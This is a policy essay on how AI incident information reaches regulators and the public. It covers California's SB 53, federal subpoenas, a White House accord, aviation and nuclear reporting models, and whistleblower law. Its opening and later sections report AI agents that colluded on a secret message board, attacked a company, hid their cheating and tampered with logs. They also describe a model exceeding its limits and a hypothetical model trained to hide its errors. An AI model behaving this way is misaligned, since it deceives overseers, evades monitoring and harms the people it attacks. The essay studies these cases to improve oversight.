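The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents came close to this description. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating and tried to interfere with logs. OpenAI had set them a hacking test, not a test of deception, so Snow's answer probably depends on the risk condition. Reasonable experts could disagree about whether hundreds of agents jointly breaking into a company and covering their tracks makes a catastrophe more likely. Under SB 53 the developer makes that judgement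 first, and if it decides the condition is not met, officials may never get to review the decision.

Ostler would have an easier decision. Its model deceives its engineers, but losing customer records is far less serious than a catastrophe, so Ostler could keep the thousand transcripts to itself.

On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to monitoring during training and testing, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026). It had opposed the bill a year earlier. The request is believable partly because the new rules would bind OpenAI too, but they would also bind its rivals, so OpenAI would be giving up less than it seems.

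### Officials who know but can't say

California keeps the reports it receives largely confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports, employee reports and summaries of risks from companies' internal use of their models from the state's public records law. Only staff with a specific need may read the risk summaries. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security.

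From 2027 the office will publish anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because there are only a handful of frontier developers. If the office wrote that about 1,200 agents had shared a secret message board, readers would know which company it meant. It may have to choose between publishing details that identify the company and publishing very little.

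Under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), a US federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must lose their job. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure, and the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in 2019. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, and the EU treaties bind officials to professional secrecy even after they leave office.

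There are good reasons to keep these reports confidential. Companies would report less if rivals could read them, and a published report could show people how to steal model weights. But secrecy also makes companies less credible when they claim, as they probably often will, that they have told the regulator everything. Suppose a company announces that it has "fully briefed the authorities" about its model. Officials would know if this were false, but if they aren't allowed to contradict the company, it can lie with little risk of the public finding out. A modest reform would be to let an agency state publicly that a company's announcement conflicts with its confidential report, without saying how.

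SB 53 is better on documents that companies must publish. A developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer does not have to say whether the missing text would change a reader's conclusions, although that is the most useful part of METR's redaction statements.

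### Subpoenas, letters and an absent witness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone furthest in compelling companies to provide evidence. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can ask for internal records that a company would never have shown METR, including any that contradict the company's advertising.

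The agency can use its powers only when it suspects an unfair or deceptive practice. Like the SEC, it would have a much weaker case for demanding Ostler's transcripts if the company had never promised that its model admits mistakes.

The public also has to wait for information that companies give to governments. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to hand over information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. The FTC published a staff report a year later, with confidential details removed.

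Congress can also subpoena evidence, and it can publish what it gets much more freely, since the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. So far it has mostly relied on voluntary requests. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called *Rogue AI*. It invited Sam Altman, who declined, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley. A congressional letter published by Capitol Releases had asked OpenAI to list, by 24 September, every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised, but a letter carries no penalty for an incomplete answer. The letter quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while".

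In Altman's absence, the senators got many of their facts from Painter. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 had joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had taken part in the attack. These details were valuable, but they came from an investigation whose dates OpenAI had chosen. Senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never report many other incidents, and METR's evidence could not show whether he was right. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants Congress to investigate the failures itself as a step towards regulation.

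Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley used the hearing to argue for making companies liable for the damage their agents cause. Liability would compensate victims and help outsiders learn what happened, because an injured company could sue and demand internal documents. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI calls the lawsuit meritless. If a judge lets it proceed, the group may obtain records that no regulator has seen, though OpenAI could ask the court to seal them.

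### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

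The companies have since agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

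The accord is hardly a channel to government, since the auditor reports to the company's own directors. A company could meet every deadline without any official or member of the public reading the auditor's findings. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat. Directors might still act on an unfavorable report, particularly if they feared being sued for ignoring it.

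The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that oversees the accord, may do more. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. They discussed no new rules at their first meeting, so it is unclear what they would do to a company that reported late.

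### Pilots who report to NASA

American pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. The crew told United, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

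Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and hazards to NASA. At least two experienced analysts read each report, and NASA alerts the FAA and others if the danger is urgent. NASA then removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive the fine or suspension as long as the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA has found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

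NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports, recently around 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. It is weaker evidence that the reports made flying safer, because safety improved for many reasons at once. NASA also warns that the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

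California has copied part of the aviation model, perhaps by accident. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and only the attorney general can sue. But the office may share reports with other agencies, and a company gets no leniency for reporting promptly. The federal task force departs further from the model. Its vice chairs include Michael, whose department buys AI, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025. Both are well placed to penalise a company that warns the task force about a near miss.

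Waiving penalties for reported incidents could also encourage carelessness. A pilot who drifts off course risks her own life as well as her passengers', so she has a strong reason to avoid doing it again even if she isn't penalized. A company that profits from haste may not have such a reason. A sensible compromise for AI, based on the FAA's conditions, could be to waive penalties for a first, unintentional incident that the company reports quickly, but still penalize concealment.

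### Inspectors with a desk at the plant

Nuclear power plants report incidents to their regulator, which also inspects the plants itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It normally keeps at least two inspectors at each of more than 50 sites. The plant's owner must give them an office and the same access as a regular employee, and may not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so that they don't become too attached to it. The NRC publishes most inspection reports online but withholds sensitive security details.

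Like the resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), METR's team at Anthropic works on site, but Anthropic can make the team leave, while a plant owner can't expel the NRC and keep operating the reactor. A resident inspector at Ostler could read the logs without an invitation, and could tell the public that the model hides errors while keeping the details of the grader confidential.

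Even this system has failed badly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel liner to hold in the pressure. Resident inspectors had been on site for years. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection largely to spare its owner the expense. The owner's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million.

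Several members of Congress want something similar for AI. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described three main proposals in December 2026, none of them yet law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in a field where METR found one developer's progress roughly doubling in speed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so outsiders could infer much more from a release than they can under the June executive order. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also create a federal regulator but would set no binding safety standards.

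### Capture, expertise, leaks and politics

Davis-Besse is good evidence that regulators can come to share a company's priorities. The danger is probably greater in AI, where many qualified inspectors will have worked for a frontier developer or hope to. Rotating inspectors helps a little, but publishing their findings helps more because outsiders can then see when an agency has ignored its own staff. The public knows the details of the NRC's failure largely because the agency's inspector general investigated it and published the findings.

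Keeping former company staff out would reduce regulatory capture but leave agencies short of expertise. SB 53 sends reports to an emergency services office, an odd choice for judging whether a model's deception raises the risk of catastrophe, and makes no provision for hiring people who could. But governments can acquire this expertise. The UK institute found Mythos 5 overstepping its limits on its own, although the institute's tests also let the model reach real people's systems, so its containment needs to improve. Inspectors, like any outside judge, would still be more reliable on narrow factual questions than on forecasts about the next model.

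Leaks are a serious worry because an agency that received every developer's reports would hold secrets from the whole industry. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. An agency can limit the damage by collecting less. Incident reports rarely need to describe training methods, and developers don't need to send the government their models' weights. Inspectors can also read sensitive records on the company's own machines, as METR does at Anthropic.

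Political misuse is harder to prevent. An administration could use confidential reports to punish a company that had criticised it, or bury an alarming report about a company it favoured. Such officials are also vulnerable to dismissal. Burns was removed from CAISI after four days, and Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025. Secrecy inside companies is open to abuse as well, and voters can at least remove a president, but that is a weak safeguard if they never learn what the reports said.

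Sending reports to several governments offers better protection than sending them to one. The White House can't easily suppress a report that California, New York and the EU also have, and a company would risk being caught if it gave each government a different account. That risk depends on whether the governments are allowed to compare reports. SB 53 lets California's officials share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention New York or the EU.

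## Whistleblower protections for AI workers

If a company leaves the same facts out of its reports to several governments, officials won't learn about them by comparing the reports. An employee who knows what is missing could tell them, but she might lose her job for it. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. The laws that protect these disclosures specify what an employee can claim if her employer punishes her anyway. They also specify who may report, about what, to whom, and how sure she must be, and they protect her only if she meets all of these conditions. Ostler's engineer, for example, could be right about a grave danger and still have no protection because she told a journalist instead of an official.

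### Three sets of rules

California's *SB 53* has protected some safety staff since January 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect many more people nationwide. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| | SB 53 (California) | S.1792 (US, proposed) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | A frontier developer's employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, shareholders, trainees, and staff of contractors and suppliers |
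| About what | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | A breach of the AI Act, including a likely future one, or conduct that defeats the purpose of its rules |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a fellow safety employee with power to investigate or correct the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act | The company's internal channel or a public authority, and in limited cases the public |
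| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to think the information true |
| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees | Interim relief and full compensation, under each country's own law |

S.1792 has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee that day. Sayidali and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They also described a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, with its own whistleblower protections. None of these had become law by then,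 and S.1792 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

SB 53 is in force, but its whistleblower protections leave out most of a developer's staff. A product engineer who happens to find a dangerous flaw while fixing something else probably isn't "responsible for" safety incidents, so she would have to rely on section 1102.5, which protects only reports of lawbreaking. SB 53's list of recipients also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. However, SB 53's whistleblower rules do not repeat section 1102.5's exclusion for trade secrets. If Ostler's engineer had a qualifying danger to report, she could tell the attorney general about the grader and keep her protection.

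Employers rarely admit to retaliating, so the outcome of a case depends heavily on who has to prove why a worker was fired. Under SB 53, the employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. S.1792 uses a similar two-step test taken from aviation law. The EU directive presumes retaliation once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm.

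Suppose Ostler fires the engineer a week after she makes a protected report, and says it fired her for copying files to her own laptop. Ostler would probably lose a retaliation case if it had reprimanded two colleagues for doing the same but kept them on, and would probably win if it had always fired people for this, even if her manager was furious about the report.

Speed also matters, because a judgement three years later comes too late to inform a decision about releasing a model. A California court can grant temporary relief on a showing of reasonable cause, must consider the chilling effect on other safety staff, and can keep its order in force during an appeal. S.1792 would send complaints through the Labor Department under the procedure in aviation law. If the department finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, it must issue a preliminary order that includes reinstatement,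 which the company's objections do not suspend. But the employee must wait for the department to investigate, and she can go to court only if the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days.

### Dangers that break no law

SB 53 protects a warning about lawful conduct only when it concerns a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A loss of customer records at Ostler would fall far below that threshold. The employee must show only that she had reasonable cause to see such a risk, not that the harm will happen.

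The engineer might still qualify by reporting a breach of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If Ostler committed in its framework to test for deception before every release and then skipped the test, she could report the omission without showing any danger. S.1792 has no equivalent provision. Luskin argues in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that it should, citing employees' complaints about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024.

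S.1792 sets a much lower threshold for danger than SB 53. It also protects warnings about lawful conduct, which LawAI considers the bill's most important feature. Sayidali and colleagues note that whistleblower law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" to protect federal employees for decades, and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. They also describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Concerns like hers would rarely meet SB 53's threshold, but S.1792 might well cover them.

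However, the bill protects a report about a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that this makes the employee prove two things instead of one, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. Ostler would certainly use this defense, since it has a fix on the way and the dispute is about whether the fix works. The engineer would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, which reduces the problem. But the phrase still adds years of legal uncertainty for little benefit, since an official can close the file if the company is already handling the danger well.

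The bill's separate protection for reports of weak security is more straightforward, because it would not require any argument about how dangerous a theft would be. It would cover a warning like William Saunders's that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's best models. The bill's protection for reports of lawbreaking covers only violations of federal law. This limits its usefulness, since the main American statutes on frontier AI are state laws. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to extend the protection to reports of violations of state AI laws.

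Lawful but dangerous conduct is less of a problem in the EU, where the AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who thinks her company has ignored such a risk can usually describe this as a suspected breach before anyone gets hurt.

### Evaluators, and going to the public

Outside evaluators may see things that a company's own staff miss or keep quiet about, such as a developer reporting only its favourable test results to a regulator. SB 53 doesn't cover these evaluators. S.1792 covers contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it may not protect evaluators at METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone a company has given access to a non-public system or safety information under a written agreement. The EU directive already covers the staff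 of a company's contractors and suppliers, which may include many evaluators.

Narrow definitions of who is covered have left whistleblowers unprotected before. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees who reported fraud at public companies. In 2010 two senators complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law that year.

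Even if S.1792 were extended to evaluators, its remedy of double back pay would not help those the company never paid. A company would punish an evaluator by cutting off its access, so a court order restoring that access would help more. Companies would object, with some justification, that they must be free to exclude evaluators who break the safety rules.

Neither American text protects anyone who goes to the press, but the EU directive does as a last resort. A worker may disclose a breach publicly if she has told the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She may go public sooner if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public interest is imminent or obvious, that the authorities would probably not act, or that reporting to them would expose her to retaliation. Gitau and colleagues recommend a similar exception for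 S.1792.

A last resort of this kind would help sceptical outsiders more than any other change to the bill. California keeps employee reports confidential, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised, combined information about them. Officials also have more reason to act if they know that an employee may eventually go public. But the employee may have misunderstood the evidence, and she can't undo a public disclosure. The waiting period reduces this risk, but it suits slower industries better than AI. Ostler plans to release its model in two months, so an engineer who waited three months would speak a month after the release, unless the danger was serious enough to excuse her from waiting.

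### Anonymous reports and rewards

SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports with all officers and directors the reporter hasn't accused, which makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning.

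Anonymity is hard to protect in a small team, though. If only six people at Ostler know about the thousand transcripts, a report that mentions the transcripts has six possible authors. A vaguer report would protect the engineer better but give the directors less to investigate. And under a quarterly schedule, Ostler's directors might not read the report until after the model's release.

None of the three sets of rules offers whistleblowers a financial reward for successful reports. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and Luskin notes that some AI employees could use its programme if their company had broken securities law. A similar programme for AI would be difficult where fines are small. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo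 put at risk when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with Ostler's $2 billion in revenue would be about $60 million, so a 30% share would be $18 million.

Large rewards might tempt people to exaggerate, or to let a problem grow before they report it. Paying only after a successful case limits the temptation to exaggerate but not the temptation to wait. Protecting employees' equity seems a better first step. Gitau and colleagues want S.1792 to mention equity explicitly, because courts disagree about whether an employee who wins her case can recover unvested shares.

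Making disclosure safer also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a whistleblower's sincerity. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose a fortune was good evidence of his. If disclosure carried no risk, more people with weak or self-serving complaints would come forward, so the decision to speak would be weaker evidence that a complaint was sincere or well founded. This is a reasonable tradeoff, because officials can check a doubtful report against a company's records but can't act on concerns that nobody dares to report.

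### What employers stand to lose

Employers have serious objections to broad protections. A training method may be very valuable to a rival, and every official who learns it could leak it. An employee usually sees only part of the evidence, so she may report a problem that another team has already solved. Someone who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a report to make herself harder to fire. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer acts within 90 days of a report, which would make this tactic more effective. Companies may also respond by letting fewer people read safety findings, leaving fewer people to spot mistakes in them.

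Limiting protection to reports made to officials and responsible colleagues addresses much of the worry about leaks. SB 53 also lets a company discipline an employee for conduct unrelated to her claim, S.1792 protects only "lawful" acts, and the EU directive doesn't excuse someone who commits a crime to get information. Lawmakers could also protect the disclosure of technical details only when officials need them. Ostler's engineer could report that a change in grading seemed to have taught the model to hide errors, and describe the grader only if an investigator asked.

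The worry that companies will restrict access to their own findings is harder to answer, because no whistleblower law can make Ostler circulate a memo. But secrecy would hurt Ostler, since its engineers can't fix problems they don't know about.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy lets staff go to regulators without permission but treats unauthorised disclosure to other outsiders as misconduct. That distinction is hard to apply to employees whose work involves talking to an outside evaluator.

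The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

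OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack. After the researchers published a letter on 8 October, the company said a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

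Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

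The letter also denied that they had leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. The site had reported on 1 September that a technique behind Astra was raising security concerns. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether design changes it called "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would weaken oversight of Astra's reasoning. Such techniques let a model do more of its thinking in internal numbers, which human reviewers can't read the way they read a written trace.

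OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Outsiders also do not know what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed Korbak to say, or how the company had treated other staff who broke the same rules. OpenAI may have ordinary reasons for silence, such as its former employees' privacy or the prospect of a lawsuit, so its silence is weak evidence of who is right. Both sides could be partly right, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively. An independent lawyer with access to the investigation file and the METR agreement could tell the public whether the evidence supported OpenAI's stated reasons, without revealing the information at issue.

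### Does any law protect talking to METR?

Suppose a Californian developer fires a safety researcher for what she told METR, all of which was true. She would probably be a covered employee under SB 53, but the law would not protect her conversations with METR, even if they concerned a catastrophic risk, because METR is neither a government authority nor one of her superiors. Section 1102.5 has the same limitation. She would have a better case if she had also raised the danger with her manager or the attorney general and could show that this contributed to her dismissal.

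S.1792 would not help the researcher much even if it were law, because its list of recipients also leaves out METR. The bill would protect "assisting in" an investigation by Congress, so if she had given METR facts for its testimony to a Senate inquiry, she could argue that she was assisting one. No court has tested that argument. The change that Gitau and colleagues propose for evaluators would protect METR's own staff when they report a company, but would not add protection for a company's employee who talks to METR.

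The EU directive comes closer to protecting workers who report to an outside evaluator such as METR, provided a member state's law covers them. It lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, so if a developer appointed its evaluator, an employee could report a suspected breach of the AI Act to that evaluator with full protection. Without such an appointment, telling METR in private counts as neither a public disclosure nor a report to a public authority.

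American lawmakers could add evaluators to the list of recipients. The risk of leaks would be small, since the company has already trusted the evaluator with secrets under an NDA. But any employee could widen a review beyond what the company had agreed to, and some companies would stop inviting evaluators. A narrower rule would protect an employee who tells an evaluator that the company has given it false or seriously misleading information. Ostler could still limit a review to one model, but it could not punish the engineer for telling METR that the error rate Ostler provided left out the long tasks.

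### Where insiders can get help

These distinctions are too fine for most employees to work out alone, so an insider should usually see a lawyer before telling anyone else or copying anything. Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project, two American non-profits, give whistleblowers legal help. Another, Psst.org, lets people deposit information in an encrypted digital safe, where its lawyers can look for others with the same concern. Two engineers who each have half the evidence might find each other this way, without either having to come forward first.

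The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) specialises in helping people who work at frontier developers. Its Third Opinion service lets them anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Ostler's engineer could ask how worrying it is when a model learns to conceal errors, and how a team might test a fix. The experts could not tell her whether Ostler's fix had worked, because they could not see the transcripts. Because AIWI also campaigns for stronger laws, including S.1792, she should get legal advice from a lawyer who represents only her.

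SB 53 lets safety staff report to the government through the California attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. In November 2025, the European AI Office opened an encrypted tool through which people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The European tool's advantage is that reports go to an office that regulates AI models, whereas the staff of a general hotline may not know what a reasoning trace is or which details to ask the caller about.

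An ombudsperson could fill some of this gap by hearing concerns in confidence, independently of management, and helping to resolve them. The 2024 *Right to Warn* letter asked for something similar. Such an office could have told the Ostler engineer whether her evidence was strong enough to take to the attorney general. It would need permission to see confidential material, through either a contract with each developer or a new law. A developer could later cancel its contract, so a law would be safer. Lawmakers would also have to add the office to the list of protected recipients, or an employee could lose her job for asking its advice.

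## How well whistleblowing has worked elsewhere

The AI whistleblower laws are too new for anyone to know how well they work. The best evidence from other fields concerns fraud against investors and the US government, where researchers can count the cases and trace what happened to the people who reported them.

### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They removed suits that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds, and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Their answer sometimes differed from the popular one, as with Enron, where they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, who became famous as the whistleblower.

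In 152 cases, someone other than the company's board or management exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of these cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the SEC only 7%. The true share for employees may be higher, since some may have secretly tipped off the journalists. But the study covers only discovered frauds, so it can't show how often employees know about a fraud and say nothing.

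Employees have an advantage over regulators because they come across evidence in their ordinary work. Financial rewards also seem to matter. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care companies do a lot of business with the government, and the False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for other differences between industries, though they could not rule out every other explanation.

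### What happens to the people who report

Among the employees in that study who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. This figure is based on only 17 people, as Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*.

A larger study used court documents from False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Employees reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases, and said the company had fired them in more than a third. Companies opened an internal investigation in just 6%. These figures rest on one side's allegations, but they agree closely with the smaller study.

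The long-term damage was milder. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' annual income was about 7% to 9% lower for up to ten years, a loss of at most $6,500 a year. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover that loss for 21 years. But under 30% of the suits ended in a settlement, so many whistleblowers presumably lost income and received nothing. Dey and colleagues also estimated each person's income from the typical income in their neighbourhood, which would miss large pay cuts among people who didn't move.

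An employee who suffers retaliation can often complain to the US Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the whistleblower provisions of more than 20 federal laws. Of 3,271 complaints that ended in fiscal 2014, OSHA dismissed 51%, employees withdrew 22%, and the two sides settled 13%, according to Safety News Alert. These figures are old, and the dismissed and withdrawn complaints weren't necessarily false. Officials may dismiss a case because the law doesn't cover the worker, as happened under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and some people who withdraw may have resolved the dispute another way. Still, an employee deciding whether to speak would be unwise to count on winning.

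The Senate's AI whistleblower bill would send complaints to the Department of Labor, whose whistleblower investigators at OSHA are already busy. OSHA completed 3,649 whistleblower cases in fiscal 2023, most about workplace safety and only 114 under Sarbanes–Oxley. Staffing figures from JD Supra imply that about 113 people now do this work, or roughly 32 cases per person a year at the 2023 rate.

Protection may not be enough to bring people forward. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections in Sarbanes–Oxley affected who exposed fraud, though their data covered only about the first two years of the law.

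### Whether rewards produce useful reports

Very few tips to the SEC's reward programme lead to an award. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people, and granted awards in 31 cases. Excluding those two people's tips, that is about one rewarded case for every 500 tips.

This ratio is crude, because awards often concern tips from earlier years and a tip can help without earning an award. But the true share can't be very high. The SEC (2026) filed 235 standalone enforcement actions in fiscal 2026. Even if each had come from a different tip, those tips would be less than 2% of the 15,000 that everyone else sent the year before. Other tips may start investigations that the SEC later drops. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the agency closed 1,095 matters without enforcement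 action in fiscal 2025.

The few whistleblowers who succeed can receive large sums. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, up from 48 awards worth about $60 million the year before.

Over half of the tips to the SEC concerned market manipulation or fraudulent investment offers, which people outside a company can easily suspect without inside knowledge. The fact that someone has complained to the SEC, as someone did about OpenAI in 2024, is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing by itself. A tip from an employee with documents deserves much more weight than the average one.

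Dey and colleagues had a better test of whether money attracts good reports or bad ones. In different years, three federal appeals courts issued rulings that increased what a whistleblower could hope to win under the False Claims Act, but only for suits in their own regions. The researchers could therefore compare courts where the incentives had grown with courts where they hadn't, across 5,138 suits. Courts with larger incentives received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit there. The share of suits it joined rose by about 3%, as did the share that ended in a settlement.

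If the extra money had mainly attracted opportunists, those shares should have fallen. Employees also did not become less likely to tell their employer first, as companies often fear they will. This is good evidence that larger rewards bring out useful information. It is weaker evidence about introducing rewards where none exist, as in AI, because the False Claims Act already offered generous rewards before the rulings.

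### Deterring wrongdoing

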